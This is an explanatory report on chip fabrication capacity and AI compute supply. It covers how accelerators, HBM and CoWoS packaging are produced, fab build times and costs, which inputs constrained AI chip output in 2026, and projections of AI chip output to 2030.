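# Chip fabrication capacity, AI compute growth and the effect of AI revenue on new fabs

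## How is an AI chip made, and what does a new fab involve?

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, often called hyperscalers) fill data centres with them. Most companies that design accelerators send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes other firms' chips in factories called fabs. One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

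Whether chip supply can keep up with a jump in demand for AI compute depends on time as well as money. An accelerator takes months to pass through a chain of factories, and adding a factory to that chain takes years.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale. Google designs the TPU and Amazon designs Trainium, mainly for their own data centres. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, Broadcom is Google's long-running engineering partner, and Amazon's partners include Marvell and Alchip. The finished design becomes a set of masks, which are stencils for the layers of the chip.

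TSMC uses the masks to print many copies of the design on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Each copy is a die. Accelerator dies are large, so one wafer yields only dozens of usable ones. These dies, called logic dies, do the accelerator's calculations.

The logic needs a constant supply of data, which ordinary memory chips elsewhere on a circuit board deliver too slowly. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The amount per accelerator has risen from 80 GB on Nvidia's H100 to 288 GB on its B300. HBM also uses a little foundry capacity. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei listed the base dies at the bottom of HBM stacks among the products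 that use the company's 3 nm lines.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a base with very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) then build the packaged accelerators into servers with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and the cloud company installs the servers in a data centre.

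Epoch AI has estimated that TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. In its newer methodology, Epoch AI keeps the 8 weeks for packaging and HBM but uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14. The 10 weeks start when the finished wafer leaves the fab. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks of that, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight.

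The 10 weeks exclude the time the wafer spends in the fab. If that is about three months, as is common for the newest processes, a customer who orders extra wafers from a line with spare capacity waits a little over five months for accelerators. Spending more cannot shorten that wait by much.

### Yield, and how many accelerators a wafer gives

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50–85% for logic dies on advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies because each one is more likely to contain a defect. Packaging also has a yield, which is 95–99% for the older form of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the version Nvidia's Blackwell chips need. A failed package is expensive because the working logic dies and HBM attached to it are discarded too.

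The number of wafers an order requires follows directly:

Logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer has room for 60 dies and each accelerator uses two, as Blackwell does. At a die yield of 70%, 42 dies work, enough for 21 accelerators. At a packaging yield of 95%, about 20 of those work, so a million accelerators need about 50,000 wafers. If the foundry raises die yield to 85%, each wafer produces about 24 accelerators, a fifth more, with no new machines.

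A wafer costs much less than the accelerators made from it. Epoch AI's median estimate is $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and around $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. In the example above, the silicon for each accelerator would cost roughly $1,000, before memory and packaging.

### Process nodes and lithography

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The names (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm) once referred to a physical length on the chip but no longer do. A newer node packs in more transistors and uses less power per calculation. For example, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC's next node, A14, would use 25–30% less power than the 2 nm node, N2, at the same speed and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area.

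The leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production, which in late 2026 were 3 nm and 2 nm. AI chips have tended to use slightly older nodes. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations use variants of TSMC's 5 nm node that are marketed as 4 nm, while Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's Rubin generation also moves to 3 nm.

Nodes differ in the fab largely in their lithography, the step that prints patterns on the wafer. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the mask's pattern onto it with light, and then etches or deposits material where the pattern allows. It repeats this for each layer. Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. A fab with only DUV can still make fairly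 fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and lowers yield.

Even the newest chips need both kinds of lithography. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 lithography layers, of which about 20 use EUV. EUV light is hard to produce. The machine drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser until it gives off EUV. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, at $300–400 million each by Patel's figures, and forecasts to 2030 depend heavily on how many it can build each year.

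### Why a design cannot simply move

When TSMC's lines are full, a chip designer can't easily switch to Samsung, Intel or an older node with spare capacity, because a chip design is tied to the process it was drawn for. Each node at each foundry has its own rules for how narrow a wire can be and how close two transistors can sit, and its transistors switch at different speeds. Moving to another process means redrawing the physical layout, rechecking the circuits' timing, paying for new masks, running test wafers and qualifying the result. On an older node, the design also takes up more area, so fewer copies fit on a wafer, and each copy uses more power.

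In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that preparing a product to make full use of an advanced process takes two to three years, and that bringing the approved product up to volume takes another one or two. He was answering a question about losing customers to Intel, so he had reason to stress how hard it is to leave TSMC. But his estimate fits with how early customers commit, since the company said it now works with them at least two to three years before production.

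Moving a design between nodes in the same family is easier. TSMC has written the design rules for A13, a slightly shrunken A14, so that A14 designs carry over. This compatibility doesn't help customers who want to switch to another foundry.

### The stages of building a fab

A fab project starts with land, power, water and permits. The builders then put up the shell, which is the building itself, and construct a cleanroom inside it. Filters keep the cleanroom's air nearly free of dust, since one speck can ruin a die. Next the builders bring in the tools (the industry's word for production machines) and hook them up. A large fab has 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 process tools, according to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte, reported in Semiconductor Digest. Each tool needs an average of 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and water, which makes 100,000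 connections to fit and check.

After installation, engineers qualify the production line by running test wafers until it produces chips that meet the specification, and customers check that the chips work in their products. The yield ramp begins only after qualification. During the ramp, the fab raises both the number of wafers it processes and the share of dies that work.

In January 2026, TSMC's Arizona site had fabs at most of these stages. The first had been in volume production since late 2024. The second fab's building was finished but still needed its tools, construction of the third had begun, and TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth.

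The time needed for permits and construction varies most from place to place. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites Exyte's totals of about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, and attributes the gap to slow permits and to American sites not working round the clock. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* also blames a less experienced workforce. Exyte makes its money from such projects and promotes its digital modelling of plants as a remedy on the same page, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. But *No Permits No Fabs*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that permitting and environmental, health and safety rules slow American fabs, though it acknowledges that the rules serve important purposes.

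### Why published durations differ

Published figures for how long a fab takes range from 19 months to seven years, mostly because they start and end the count at different points. The shortest long-run average comes from CSET's study of roughly 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

| Duration | What it counts | Source |
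|---|---|---|
| 682 days (about 22 months) | Start of construction to production, world average for 1990–2020 | Tom's Hardware, on CSET |
| About 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe, 38 in the US | Permits and design to the first production wafers | Semiconductor Digest, on Exyte |
| Two to three years | Building a new fab | TSMC, April 2026 |
| Three to five years | The same, plus one to two years to ramp up output | TSMC, April 2026 |
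| Five to seven years | Developing a new node, building capacity for it and ramping up | TSMC, July 2026 |

The CSET average includes many fabs for processes far simpler than today's, so it probably understates how long a modern fab takes. The estimate of five to seven years is for a node that does not exist yet. For more capacity on a node that TSMC already runs, such as 3 nm, the relevant estimate is two to three years until the fab starts producing and three to five until it produces at full rate.

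A press announcement can make the wait for a new fab look shorter than it is. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due to start in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. But the site lies among fabs that TSMC already operates, in the country where construction is fastest, and a company usually starts planning well before it announces a fab. Production also takes one to two years to ramp up, by Wei's estimate, so the fab would reach full output between early 2029 and mid-2030.

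### What a fab costs

Firm prices for a single leading-edge fab are scarce, and neither TSMC nor the city has disclosed the cost or capacity of the new one in Tainan. The best recent guide is Arizona, where TSMC added $100 billion to its plans in July 2026. Wei told an analyst that the money would pay for "four or more" fabs, which is up to $25 billion each on average. The total includes both wafer fabs for 2 nm and below and packaging plants, which cost less, so a wafer fab may well cost more than the average.

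Fab construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but the process tools cost roughly the same in both places, according to the Semiconductor Digest report. An American fab as a whole therefore costs less than twice as much as a Taiwanese one, contrary to an often-repeated claim. For example, if construction made up a third of the total cost in Taiwan (an invented share), doubling it would raise the total by a third.

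TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, of which 70–80% goes to advanced process technologies. At $25 billion per fab, the whole budget would pay for about two and a half fabs.

### Three speeds of supply

"Chip supply" can mean the output of production lines already running, the output that new tools could add in existing cleanrooms, or the output of fabs not yet built. People debating whether supply can keep up often switch between these meanings.

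A foundry can supply more AI chips from its existing lines within months by raising yield, reducing tool idle time and giving AI customers wafers it would otherwise sell to phone makers. Individual productivity gains tend to be small, but they add up at a company of TSMC's size. In January 2026, Wei gave the example of a 1% or 2% improvement from using AI in TSMC's own fabs.

Converting existing tools is more effective. TSMC is refitting some of its 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers, which avoids the wait for a new building. But every refitted tool reduces capacity at 5 nm, the process used to make Blackwell. Conversion helps AI compute to the extent that demand has moved on to 3 nm chips such as Rubin, or that the lost 5 nm wafers would have gone into something other than AI.

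Installing new tools takes longer, even when the cleanroom is ready. The second Arizona fab's building was complete by January 2026, its tools were still going in that October, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027. This suggests that a whole fab takes at least a year and a half to go from empty cleanroom to first output. Adding a few tools to a running fab should be faster because the pipes, power and trained staff are already there, but the tools still have to arrive. Wei said in April that TSMC was pressing its equipment suppliers to deliver early, but that supply was still very tight.

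Chipmakers can also run out of floor space. TSMC plans to wind down two old fabs, one for six-inch wafers and one for eight-inch, and use the space to support its leading-edge business. This may be a sign that it is short of cleanroom space.

Packaging capacity grows faster than logic capacity because the process is simpler. Industry estimates that Epoch AI collected put CoWoS packaging capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Leading-edge logic capacity has not grown at a comparable rate. Doubling it within a year would require fabs that companies had started building years earlier.

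New fabs are the slowest of the three ways to add capacity, but the only one that isn't limited to small gains. In January, Wei was asked whether the year's investment, then put at $52–56 billion, would bring supply and demand into balance by 2027. He answered that its contribution to output would be "almost none" in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. The money was meant to increase output in 2028 and 2029, and until then the company would rely on productivity.

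Chip buyers can build data centres faster than chipmakers can build fabs. According to Patel, a data centre takes less than a year to build, and eight months in Amazon's fastest cases. A cloud company that decides in January to expand can have a powered building by the following winter, but the chips to fill it must come from fabs whose construction began two or three years earlier.

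## Is fab capacity limiting AI compute now?

In late 2026 fab capacity is limiting AI compute, if memory fabs are counted as well as logic fabs. TSMC can't make enough 3 nm wafers to meet demand, and HBM makers can't fill their orders either. The logic shortage is newer. In 2025 accelerators used only about an eighth of the world's advanced logic wafers, and packaging and memory limited their production.

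### How to recognise a binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets total output, so that more of any other input adds nothing. Each accelerator design needs roughly fixed amounts of logic, HBM, packaging and power, and an extra stack of memory can't replace a missing logic die. The number of accelerators that companies can put to work is therefore the smallest of these four:

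- working logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per accelerator
- packaging capacity ÷ packaging per accelerator
- available power ÷ power per accelerator

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's supply of logic chips is enough for 10 million accelerators, HBM for 9 million, packaging for 11 million and power for 12 million. The industry could then run only 9 million accelerators. More HBM would raise that number until it reached 10 million, when logic would become the limit. A new logic fab would not help before then.

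When an input is scarce, its makers run their factories at full capacity, ration the output among customers and usually raise prices. This can happen with several inputs at once, so it doesn't show which one is limiting production. Unused stock elsewhere in the supply chain is better evidence. Finished logic dies pile up if memory is the limit, and finished accelerators pile up if power is.

Companies rarely build up large stockpiles of one input while waiting for another. A company that can't get enough memory will order fewer logic wafers, and suppliers avoid building capacity that another shortage would leave idle. Several inputs therefore tend to run short at about the same time, and the one that limits output can differ from company to company.

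### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI accelerators. Because components go into a chip weeks before it ships, Epoch AI compared the accelerators of 2025 with component supply from slightly earlier, which for logic was roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

| Component | How Epoch AI estimated world supply | Supply behind 2025's chips | Share of the four designers |
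|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | TSMC's revenue from these nodes ÷ wafer price, scaled up because TSMC has about 90% of the market | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | Micron's public estimates of the size of the market | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | Industry estimates of year-end capacity, with a straight line between them | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

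To estimate how much of each component the designers used, Epoch AI divided each company's chip revenue by estimated prices to get a number of chips, then added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It used die sizes, yields and memory per chip to convert those totals into logic wafers, packaging wafers and dollars of HBM. It estimated that the four designers' accelerators used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers.

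Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and a most likely value. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the shares, to produce a median and a 90% interval. The simulation draws each input independently, which would understate the uncertainty if several estimates were wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI also left out parts held in stock for Google and Amazon, so it probably undercounted AI demand slightly. But even if the logic figure were too low by half, AI would have used only about a quarter of advanced logic, far below its share of HBM and packaging.

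These shares don't by themselves show whether capacity is scarce. AI chips use nearly all the world's HBM and CoWoS because few other products need them, and would do so even in a glut. Makers of phones, PCs and networking chips were using the 88% of logic capacity that AI chips did not. VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call records that capacity for AI chips was already very tight in both wafer production and packaging.

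The shares are more useful for showing which buyers AI companies were competing with. In 2025, an AI company that wanted more logic could outbid a phone maker for wafers, but one that wanted more HBM was mostly bidding against other AI companies, so any extra it bought mostly came out of their supply. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as the "softer constraint" of 2024 and 2025.

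In the explorer, the four designers' share of CoWoS packaging supply is roughly 80–85%, compared with over 90% in the earlier study. Timing probably explains most of the difference. The study averaged over a period that began in late 2024, when the four took nearly everything TSMC could package, while the explorer's figure is from after TSMC had almost doubled its capacity. The four designers' use of packaging still grew, since 80–85% of capacity at the end of 2025 was about one and a half times TSMC's total capacity a year earlier.

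The remaining 15–20% may include unused capacity, but also chips by other designers, stock held by partners and modelling error, according to Epoch AI's notes on the explorer. Epoch AI considers its annual figures more reliable than its quarterly ones.

Memory supply tightened as packaging became easier to get. The four designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025, partly because new American export controls had closed the Chinese market. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before that market closed. Better evidence of a shortage is that, according to Epoch AI, some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

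Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on accelerator components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14%. Total component spending by the four designers rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

### The move to 3 nm in 2026

AI companies could outbid phone makers for logic chip capacity as long as they needed only a small share of it. In 2026 they all began to need the same process, TSMC's 3 nm node (N3). Google and AMD already had chips on N3. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 joined them, along with the newest networking chips and Nvidia's Vera, the CPU that works alongside Rubin.

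Phone and PC chips were still using 3 nm capacity. The market research firm TrendForce said in April that high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to 2 nm in large numbers. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) adds that Samsung and Intel lag behind TSMC at 3 nm. Because chip designs are fixed years ahead, most customers could not avoid the wait for TSMC's 3 nm capacity by redesigning their chips.

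In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, even though TSMC was adding capacity. It also forecast that N3 lines would run at more than 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because nominal capacity is a planning figure, which TSMC can exceed, for example by sending some steps to other fabs. The forecasts used models of chip supply and demand that SemiAnalysis sells to its clients.

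Epoch AI's 12% and SemiAnalysis's 60% cover different nodes and chips, so they don't show that AI's share of advanced logic rose fivefold in a year. Epoch AI's figure covers 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together and counts only accelerators from four designers. The SemiAnalysis figure covers 3 nm alone and includes CPUs and networking chips. Still, the new accelerators need 3 nm wafers, and spare 5 nm wafers can't be used to make Rubin chips.

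Reports from later in the year fit the model. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) put TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, which was still too little to meet demand, and prices were expected to rise in the second half. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that 3 nm and 2 nm capacity and CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply in mid-September, and that TSMC was adjusting how much each customer received. Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3 nm wafers.

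TSMC's accounts show the shift too. Revenue in dollars rose 16% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Meanwhile, 3 nm's share of wafer revenue rose from 30% to 33% and 5 nm's fell from 33% to 28%, according to the October earnings call transcript published by 张 in *台积电法说会*. If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, 3 nm sales rose by about 28% and 5 nm sales fell slightly. Some of the growth in 3 nm sales may come from higher prices, and some from the 5 nm tools that TSMC is refitting for 3 nm.

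TSMC also acknowledges rationing its wafers. In July, Wei said it was working with customers to divide them between CPUs, graphics processors and custom accelerators. He doesn't take customers' forecasts at face value because he expects each company's chief executive to be aggressive, and "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC plans around its own, more cautious estimate of demand, which still exceeds what it can supply.

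In October TSMC repeated that demand exceeded supply, even after allowing for customers' finances and the power available to them. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. But according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei said on the same call that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because TSMC was expanding while customers kept raising their orders. The forecast for 2027 is therefore less certain than the claim that demand already exceeds supply.

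TSMC had a reason to sound confident that week, since chip shares were falling across Asia on fears of a slowdown in AI spending. But other evidence supports its claim of a shortage. Customers are paying more for 3 nm wafers, and SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion from its own count of chips and wafers.

Sources agree less about why TSMC can't make more chips. Chiam and colleagues blamed a lack of cleanroom space. In June, Wei said that machines for making advanced chips were also in short supply, but in July TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company did not foresee "any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'* that by December TSMC was blaming a shortage of machines for its maxed-out wafer supply. Both explanations can be right, since a fab needs cleanroom space before it can install the machines.

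### Taking wafers from phones

Until new fabs open, the largest source of extra 3 nm wafers for AI is the supply that would otherwise go to other customers, above all phone makers. Chiam and colleagues expected phone chips to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026, a little over a fifth of a year's output at the capacity TechNode reported. They calculated what would happen if TSMC used some of those wafers for AI chips instead.

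If TSMC moved a quarter of them, about 109,000 wafers, it could make roughly 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. The Rubin figure is low partly because its dies are very large, and perhaps also because each GPU needs a share of a Vera CPU and of networking chips made on the same node.

The extra logic chips would be useless without memory. Each Rubin carries 288 GB of HBM, like the B300, so 0.7 million of them would need about 200 million GB. The SemiAnalysis figures imply total HBM demand of about 4.3 billion GB in 2026, so the extra Rubins would add nearly 5% to demand when suppliers had already sold all their HBM. They would also need packaging and about 2 gigawatts of power, assuming each drew 3 kW including its share of the server and cooling.

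Making fewer phones might also free enough memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in sales of consumer devices would free about 1.4 billion GB of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers. HBM is made from DRAM chips but takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would produce about 350–460 million GB of HBM, roughly twice what the extra Rubins need.

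A modest fall in phone sales could in theory supply both the logic and the memory, but memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%, so most of the freed capacity probably had a buyer. Ordinary DRAM had also become so expensive that it earned at least as much as HBM did under existing contracts. Memory makers therefore had little reason to switch to HBM unless AI companies offered a higher price.

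The memory shortage also helps to free logic wafers by raising phone prices, which leads people to buy fewer phones and phone makers to order fewer processors. In March, phone companies were still placing orders on the assumption that sales would grow slightly this year, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of a little over 10%. TSMC could give the wafers from cancelled orders to AI customers, who would then need even more HBM.

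Reallocation can't go on for long, because AI's share of the node can't exceed 100%. The arithmetic is simple:

Growth in AI wafers = (new AI share ÷ old AI share) × (new total output ÷ old total output)

If AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm (N3) wafers rises from 60% to 86%, AI gets 43% more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity. A further rise to 100% gives it only 16% more. After that, AI's supply of N3 wafers can grow only as fast as total N3 output, which is slow to expand because it requires building fabs and refitting tools.

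TSMC is very unlikely to overcome this limit at its usual growth rate. In October it said that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박. Most of the capacity it adds from now on will be at the leading edge, so 3 nm and 2 nm capacity should grow faster than the total. TSMC expects yearly capacity for the 2 nm family to more than double in 2027.

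Phone makers still buy leading-edge chips. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026, although TSMC ships many of the chips for autumn phone launches in that quarter. Some phone makers are giving up 3 nm wafers as part of a long-planned move to 2 nm, which temporarily frees 3 nm capacity for AI chips. But AMD's MI400 already uses 2 nm for its main computing dies, and as other accelerators follow, AI companies will compete with phone makers for 2 nm capacity.

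### Does memory run out first?

The best evidence that memory is the tighter limit comes from SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of HBM. In October 2026, it warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030. Long-term contracts already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In July, its chief executive had predicted that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

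Its rivals are in much the same position. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026), citing Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory under multi-year contracts.

Some of the more dramatic claims should be treated with caution. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that requests for HBM were more than twice what SK Hynix could ship. But a customer who fears a shortage may ask two suppliers for the same memory, so requests can exceed real needs. The claim that SK Hynix has sold out through 2029 also includes deals still under negotiation. Investors also have doubts. Even after a jump on the October results, SK Hynix's shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak.

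Prices may make the memory shortage look worse than it is compared with the logic shortage. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter, against 59% at TSMC. But TSMC, unlike SK Hynix, raises prices only moderately and decides who gets wafers, so its prices understate how much customers would pay. Its CEO, C.C. Wei, said in July that he was jealous of memory makers' margins but would not suddenly multiply his prices by four or five, because his customers could not survive it.

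A change to Rubin's memory specification may be better evidence than prices. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia lowered the required memory speed by 13% so that more of the available HBM would qualify. Suppliers had struggled to reach the original speed at a good yield. A company would accept slower memory only if it expected to get more chips as a result, so the change suggests that memory was limiting at least some Rubin production. This is a single report, but it fits what Chiam and colleagues wrote in March about the difficulty of meeting the specification.

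In principle, memory makers have more room to shift production than TSMC has on 3 nm. The SemiAnalysis figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of all DRAM by memory capacity but roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers, because it needs more wafers per gigabyte. However, AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, so moving wafers to HBM would leave less memory for the same servers that need the accelerators. Each Vera CPU comes with 1,536 GB of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor.

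Chiam and colleagues rank logic as the first limit and memory as the next. Epoch AI's explorer puts memory first, with a shortage lasting through 2027, and 3 nm logic next as its supply tightens. The two analyses are closer than their rankings suggest, since in both, solving one shortage would immediately make the other the limit. News since they were published has strengthened the case for memory, which by late 2026 is at least as plausible a limit as logic. A memory shortage is also a shortage of fab capacity, because memory makers need cleanrooms, tools and years of construction to increase output.

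### Packaging

Sources disagree about how scarce packaging capacity is. Chiam and colleagues described it in March as tight but easing, and argued that TSMC was sizing its CoWoS lines to match its supply of 3 nm wafers because any extra packaging capacity would sit idle. Four months later Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth."

He was answering a question about EMIB-T, an Intel packaging technology that competes with CoWoS, and he welcomed it because he said it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if some customers could have used more TSMC wafers but had nowhere to package them. For those customers, packaging was the binding constraint in July 2026. But packaging matters less to TSMC than wafers do, so it was easy for him to welcome a rival's packaging product, and his answer isn't enough to conclude that packaging was the constraint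 for the whole industry.

Different customers probably faced different limits. TrendForce reports that Nvidia anticipated the shortages and booked large amounts of 3 nm and 4 nm wafers, CoWoS, HBM and circuit-board materials before others did. Google was slower to secure some key components, and the resulting shortages held back its growth. A company in Google's position can be short of the special glass cloth used in substrates while Nvidia is short of fast enough memory.

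Packaging is nonetheless the shortage that companies can fix soonest. Specialist packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor already take some of the overflow, and Google and Amazon have started using Intel's EMIB packaging. 3 nm logic has no comparable alternative suppliers. TrendForce expects TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by over 60% by 2027, and expects the severe packaging shortage to ease slightly by then.

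### Power

Wei has more than once rejected the view that power is the binding constraint on AI compute. If it were, more fabs would only produce chips that nobody could switch on. At the January 2026 earnings call he said that the big cloud companies had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and it called the feedback good.

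TSMC sells the chips, so it has an interest in saying that customers can plug them in. But if it is wrong and customers stop ordering, it will be left with expensive fabs. In July, Wei said TSMC was checking buildings, locations and server racks to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory. Those are the right things to check, but the only account of the results comes from TSMC.

Chiam and colleagues found in March that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, by then almost two generations old, and that small cloud providers had no spare clusters. This shows that working compute was scarce, but not necessarily because of a chip shortage, since a lack of powered buildings would also raise rents for the machines already running.

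Data centre delays are real. Ganglani lists continued bottlenecks in data centre construction among the fears that had driven down AI-related shares by October. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that Wei himself named power among the things the industry needs more of when he said in June that supply "restrictions are everywhere."

A cloud company whose building is late, however, can often send the accelerators to another site that is ready or let another buyer have them. Chips would pile up only if powered space ran out almost everywhere at once. TSMC says its inspections found no sign of that, and customers are still paying more to get wafers sooner. This evidence suggests that power constraints affect where many accelerators go and delay some of them, but the supply of logic and memory chips limits the total number.

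## How many AI chips could the world make by 2030?

Chipmakers could probably make enough AI chips in 2030 to fill about 95 gigawatts of data centres, up from more than 20 gigawatts in 2026. That would be roughly 33 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The plausible range is about 40 to 185 gigawatts, depending mostly on how many EUV machines ASML can deliver in time. The estimate also assumes that someone will pay for the chips and the data centres to house them, which would cost nearly $5 trillion a year at 2026 prices.

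### Epoch AI's forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030. It measured size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros. Compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and would reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030 at that pace. Epoch AI checked whether power, chips, data or communication delays would prevent this.

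For chips, it counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. The estimate had three main steps:

- Fabs were making between 100,000 and 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, which at the time meant 5 nm and 3 nm. If output grew by 5–20% a year, they would make 10–37 million wafers in total by 2030.
- About 20% of those wafers would go to data-centre GPUs.
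- A single developer would own 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of its share for training, in a run lasting two to nine months.

The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 2e15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 100 million of them would need a little over four months to perform 9e29 operations.

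Epoch AI expected power to run out before chips. An H100 uses about 1.7 kW, including its share of server and cooling power, and chips were on track to become about four times as efficient by 2030. At that efficiency, 100 million H100-equivalents would still need over 40 gigawatts, while the American company with the most power could supply only about 8 gigawatts to one training run. Mainly for this reason, the overall forecast was 2e29 FLOP rather than 9e29.

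The power forecast has proved the least accurate. Epoch AI expected the capacity of all American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with AI using about 30 of those gigawatts. In March 2026, Patel estimated that the United States would add roughly 20 gigawatts that year alone. Epoch AI had deliberately relied on forecasts from utilities and independent analysts, and had warned that it didn't know how far power could grow if companies pursued it aggressively. Companies did pursue it aggressively, and by late 2026 chips were scarcer than power.

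Epoch AI was right that packaging and HBM would limit production first. CoWoS packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, faster than the 60% annual growth Epoch AI noted in TSMC's plans. Wafer output also seems to have grown faster than 5–20%. The central estimate for TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines was 2.2 million wafers a year in early 2024, while Epoch AI's later study implies about 3 million for the year to August 2025. The two estimates use different methods, so some of the apparent growth may not be real.

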